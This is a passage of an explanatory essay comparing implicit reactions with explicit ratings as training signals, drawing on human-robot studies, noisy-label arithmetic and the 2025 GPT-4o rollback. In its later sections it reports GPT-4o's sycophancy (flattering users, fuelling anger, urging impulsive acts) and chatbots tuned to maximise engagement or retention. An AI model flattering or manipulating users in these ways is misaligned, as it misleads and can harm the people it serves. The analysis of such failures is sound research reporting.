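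The researchers had 194 people play two games of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner while a webcam recorded them. In one game, the partner came over to help early, and in the other it first finished off the enemies on its own side. After each game, the players answered questions about the partner, such as how much they liked its behaviour and how annoying it was. At the end, they said which partner they preferred, if either. The researchers tried to predict this final choice, first from the earlier answers alone, and then with the players' facial expressions, gaze and head movements added.

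They measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Guessing each answer as often as it occurred scored 0.33.

| Prediction method | Survey answers | Survey answers and nonverbal reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 |

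Adding reactions to the survey answers improved three of the four methods. This is a fairly demanding test, because the survey asked for far more detail than a thumbs-up gives. However, the researchers reported the best result from several ways of preparing the data, and there were many more ways to prepare the nonverbal data than the survey answers, so the combined version had more chances to score well by luck. They partly offset this by tuning the methods' settings on the survey answers alone, but gains of 0.03 to 0.06 among 194 people are still weak evidence.

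Adding information about the game also helped, raising the best score to 0.60. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a player who looked confused and upset after losing a life for the first time, though the look seemed at first to be a reaction to the partner. Candon found learning from such reactions alone so hard that she turned to combining them with explicit feedback.

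Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later compared explicit and implicit feedback from the same people in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*. In the study, 21 people assembled pizzas while a robot arm passed them ingredients. Each person chose a preference from a list, such as putting the cheese on before the sauce, and could press a button to approve or disapprove of what the robot did. Their own actions served as implicit feedback, because someone who adds the cheese first probably wants the robot to pass it first.

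| Feedback | Error in the estimated preferences | Robot actions that would conflict with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 1.01 | 47% |
| People's own actions | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

People's actions appeared more informative than their button presses, and combining the two gave the lowest error in the estimated preferences. But differences this large could arise by chance ($p = 0.07$), and the combination didn't reduce conflicts any further than actions alone. The robot also had an action to learn from at every step, while people pressed the buttons only when they chose to. Adding cheese isn't a sanction, so the study provides little evidence about whether a frown would have helped.

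Another way to get more information is to prompt people to rate more often. In a study of a robot that played Space Invaders alongside people, players rarely pressed the feedback buttons because they were concentrating on the game. Candon reports that people gave feedback more quickly and more often when the robot reminded them just before it changed its behaviour. But Chang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied.

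### When volume makes up for noise

A company could collect many more reactions than ratings, so reactions might be more useful overall even if each one is much less reliable. Suppose 52% of users prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, and a company wants to find out which is more popular. If it knew each sampled user's preference for certain, it would need about 2,400 users to reduce the 95% margin of error to two percentage points, the difference between A's share and 50%.

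Now suppose the company has to infer each preference from a reaction, and the inference is right 64% of the time, whichever chatbot the user prefers. The share of labels favouring A will be

$$0.52 \times 0.64 + 0.48 \times 0.36 = 0.5056$$

A now exceeds half by only 0.56 points, and shrinking the margin of error to that size takes about 30,600 labels, or 13 times as many. In general, if labels are right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the number needed to match one clean label is

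$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

Matching the information in one accurate rating takes about 100 reactions at 55% accuracy, 13 at 64% and 3 at 80%. If users accurately rated 2% of replies and the company could read a reaction to every reply, it would have 50 reactions for each rating. At 64% accuracy, those 50 reactions would be worth about four ratings.

That calculation applies to averages over many people, so it doesn't help much with a single cover letter, which has only one reader. Even if 13 people with the same wishes read the letter and each reaction had an independent 64% chance of being right, a majority vote would be right only 85% of the time.

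The errors may not be independent, either. Suppose B's answers are harder to follow, so people spend longer on them, and the predictor wrongly treats the extra time as a sign of interest. It correctly identifies 60% of the people who prefer A and 68% of those who prefer B. Its overall accuracy is still 64%, but now only 47% of the labels favour A, so the company would conclude that B was more popular.

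If $b$ is the bias that all the labels share and $v$ is the variance of a single label, the expected squared error of an average over $n$ labels is

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

Collecting more labels reduces only the second term. To estimate $b$, the company needs other evidence of what people prefer, such as careful ratings from a random sample of users. In the example, a few hundred ratings might not be enough to show which chatbot was more popular, but they could show that the predictor identified one group's preferences more accurately than the other's.

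Reactions can also help a system decide when to ask for a rating, as *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) proposes. Take the earlier example of a household robot that makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 actions and sees 55 scowls, 6 of them after mistakes. If it asked its owner what was wrong after every scowl, it would uncover 6 mistakes with 55 questions, compared with about one if it asked the same number at random moments. The scowls would be useful for this even though most were false alarms. The robot would still need to ask some questions at random, because 14 of the 20 mistakes drew no scowl.

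### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o rollback

Explicit ratings are imperfect labels. People who rate replies may differ from those who don't, much as with reactions, and people can approve of a reply for bad reasons. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

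The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have contributed to the sycophancy, including new ways of using ChatGPT's memory, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

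Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried it on a small group of users, and their ratings, choices between pairs of replies and "usage patterns" were good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because users seemed to like it. The company later called the release the wrong decision.

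OpenAI doesn't say whether its usage patterns included how often people came back, or how much weight it gave them. A return visit is an implicit reaction, so if people returned more often to the flattering model, ratings and implicit reactions would both have favored it. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes how this could become routine, with a company testing every change on some of its users and keeping only the changes that meet its retention targets. The essay is a prediction about the industry, not evidence of how OpenAI chose this model.

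Other implicit reactions might not have revealed the problem either. People who enjoy flattery smile, keep talking and have little to correct. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that one of the first signs of trouble came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from users describing incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. A system that monitored for disapproval would have detected none in those messages.

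A reaction is therefore most useful when it is wrong in different cases from the rating. Users may reward flattery with both a smile and a thumbs-up, so recording both could make a company more confident without making it better informed. A message from a user who followed the chatbot's advice and regretted it would add more. OpenAI drew a similar lesson about timing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

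User feedback also helped expose the mistake. Within two days of the release, OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares equal amounts of ratings and reactions from the same users. Chang and colleagues come closest, since they trained models on workers' choices and on mouse movements from the same 695 comparisons. But the mouse predictor also used the choices, and its training method was different. The 2026 pizza study by Candon and colleagues compared button presses and actions from the same people but didn't equalise how much of each the robot received.

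A fairer experiment would randomly assign similar conversations from the same users to training on ratings, reactions or both. A fourth version would use ratings and reactions shuffled between conversations. If real reactions did no better than shuffled ones, any improvement would have come from something else in the training. Each version would have the same budget for users' time, equipment and any ratings needed to learn what the reactions mean, so the ratings-only version could pay for more ratings with the money saved on cameras.

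The experiment would also need a measure of success that none of the versions was trained on. For cover letters, an expert could check each letter against the applicant's history, and applicants could rate the letters again after using them. Judging the versions by immediate thumbs-up ratings would favour the one trained on those ratings, just as measuring conversation length favoured the chatbots on Chai that had learned to keep people talking.

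Researchers would need to report results for disapproval separately. Most of the evidence here comes from reading time, smiles and people's own actions, and combining those with frowns could hide whether the frowns contributed anything. The text-only baseline would also need to be a current language model with access to each user's past conversations. Chang and colleagues' text models had no information about the person choosing between the replies, and past conversations might already contain some of the information in the mouse data.
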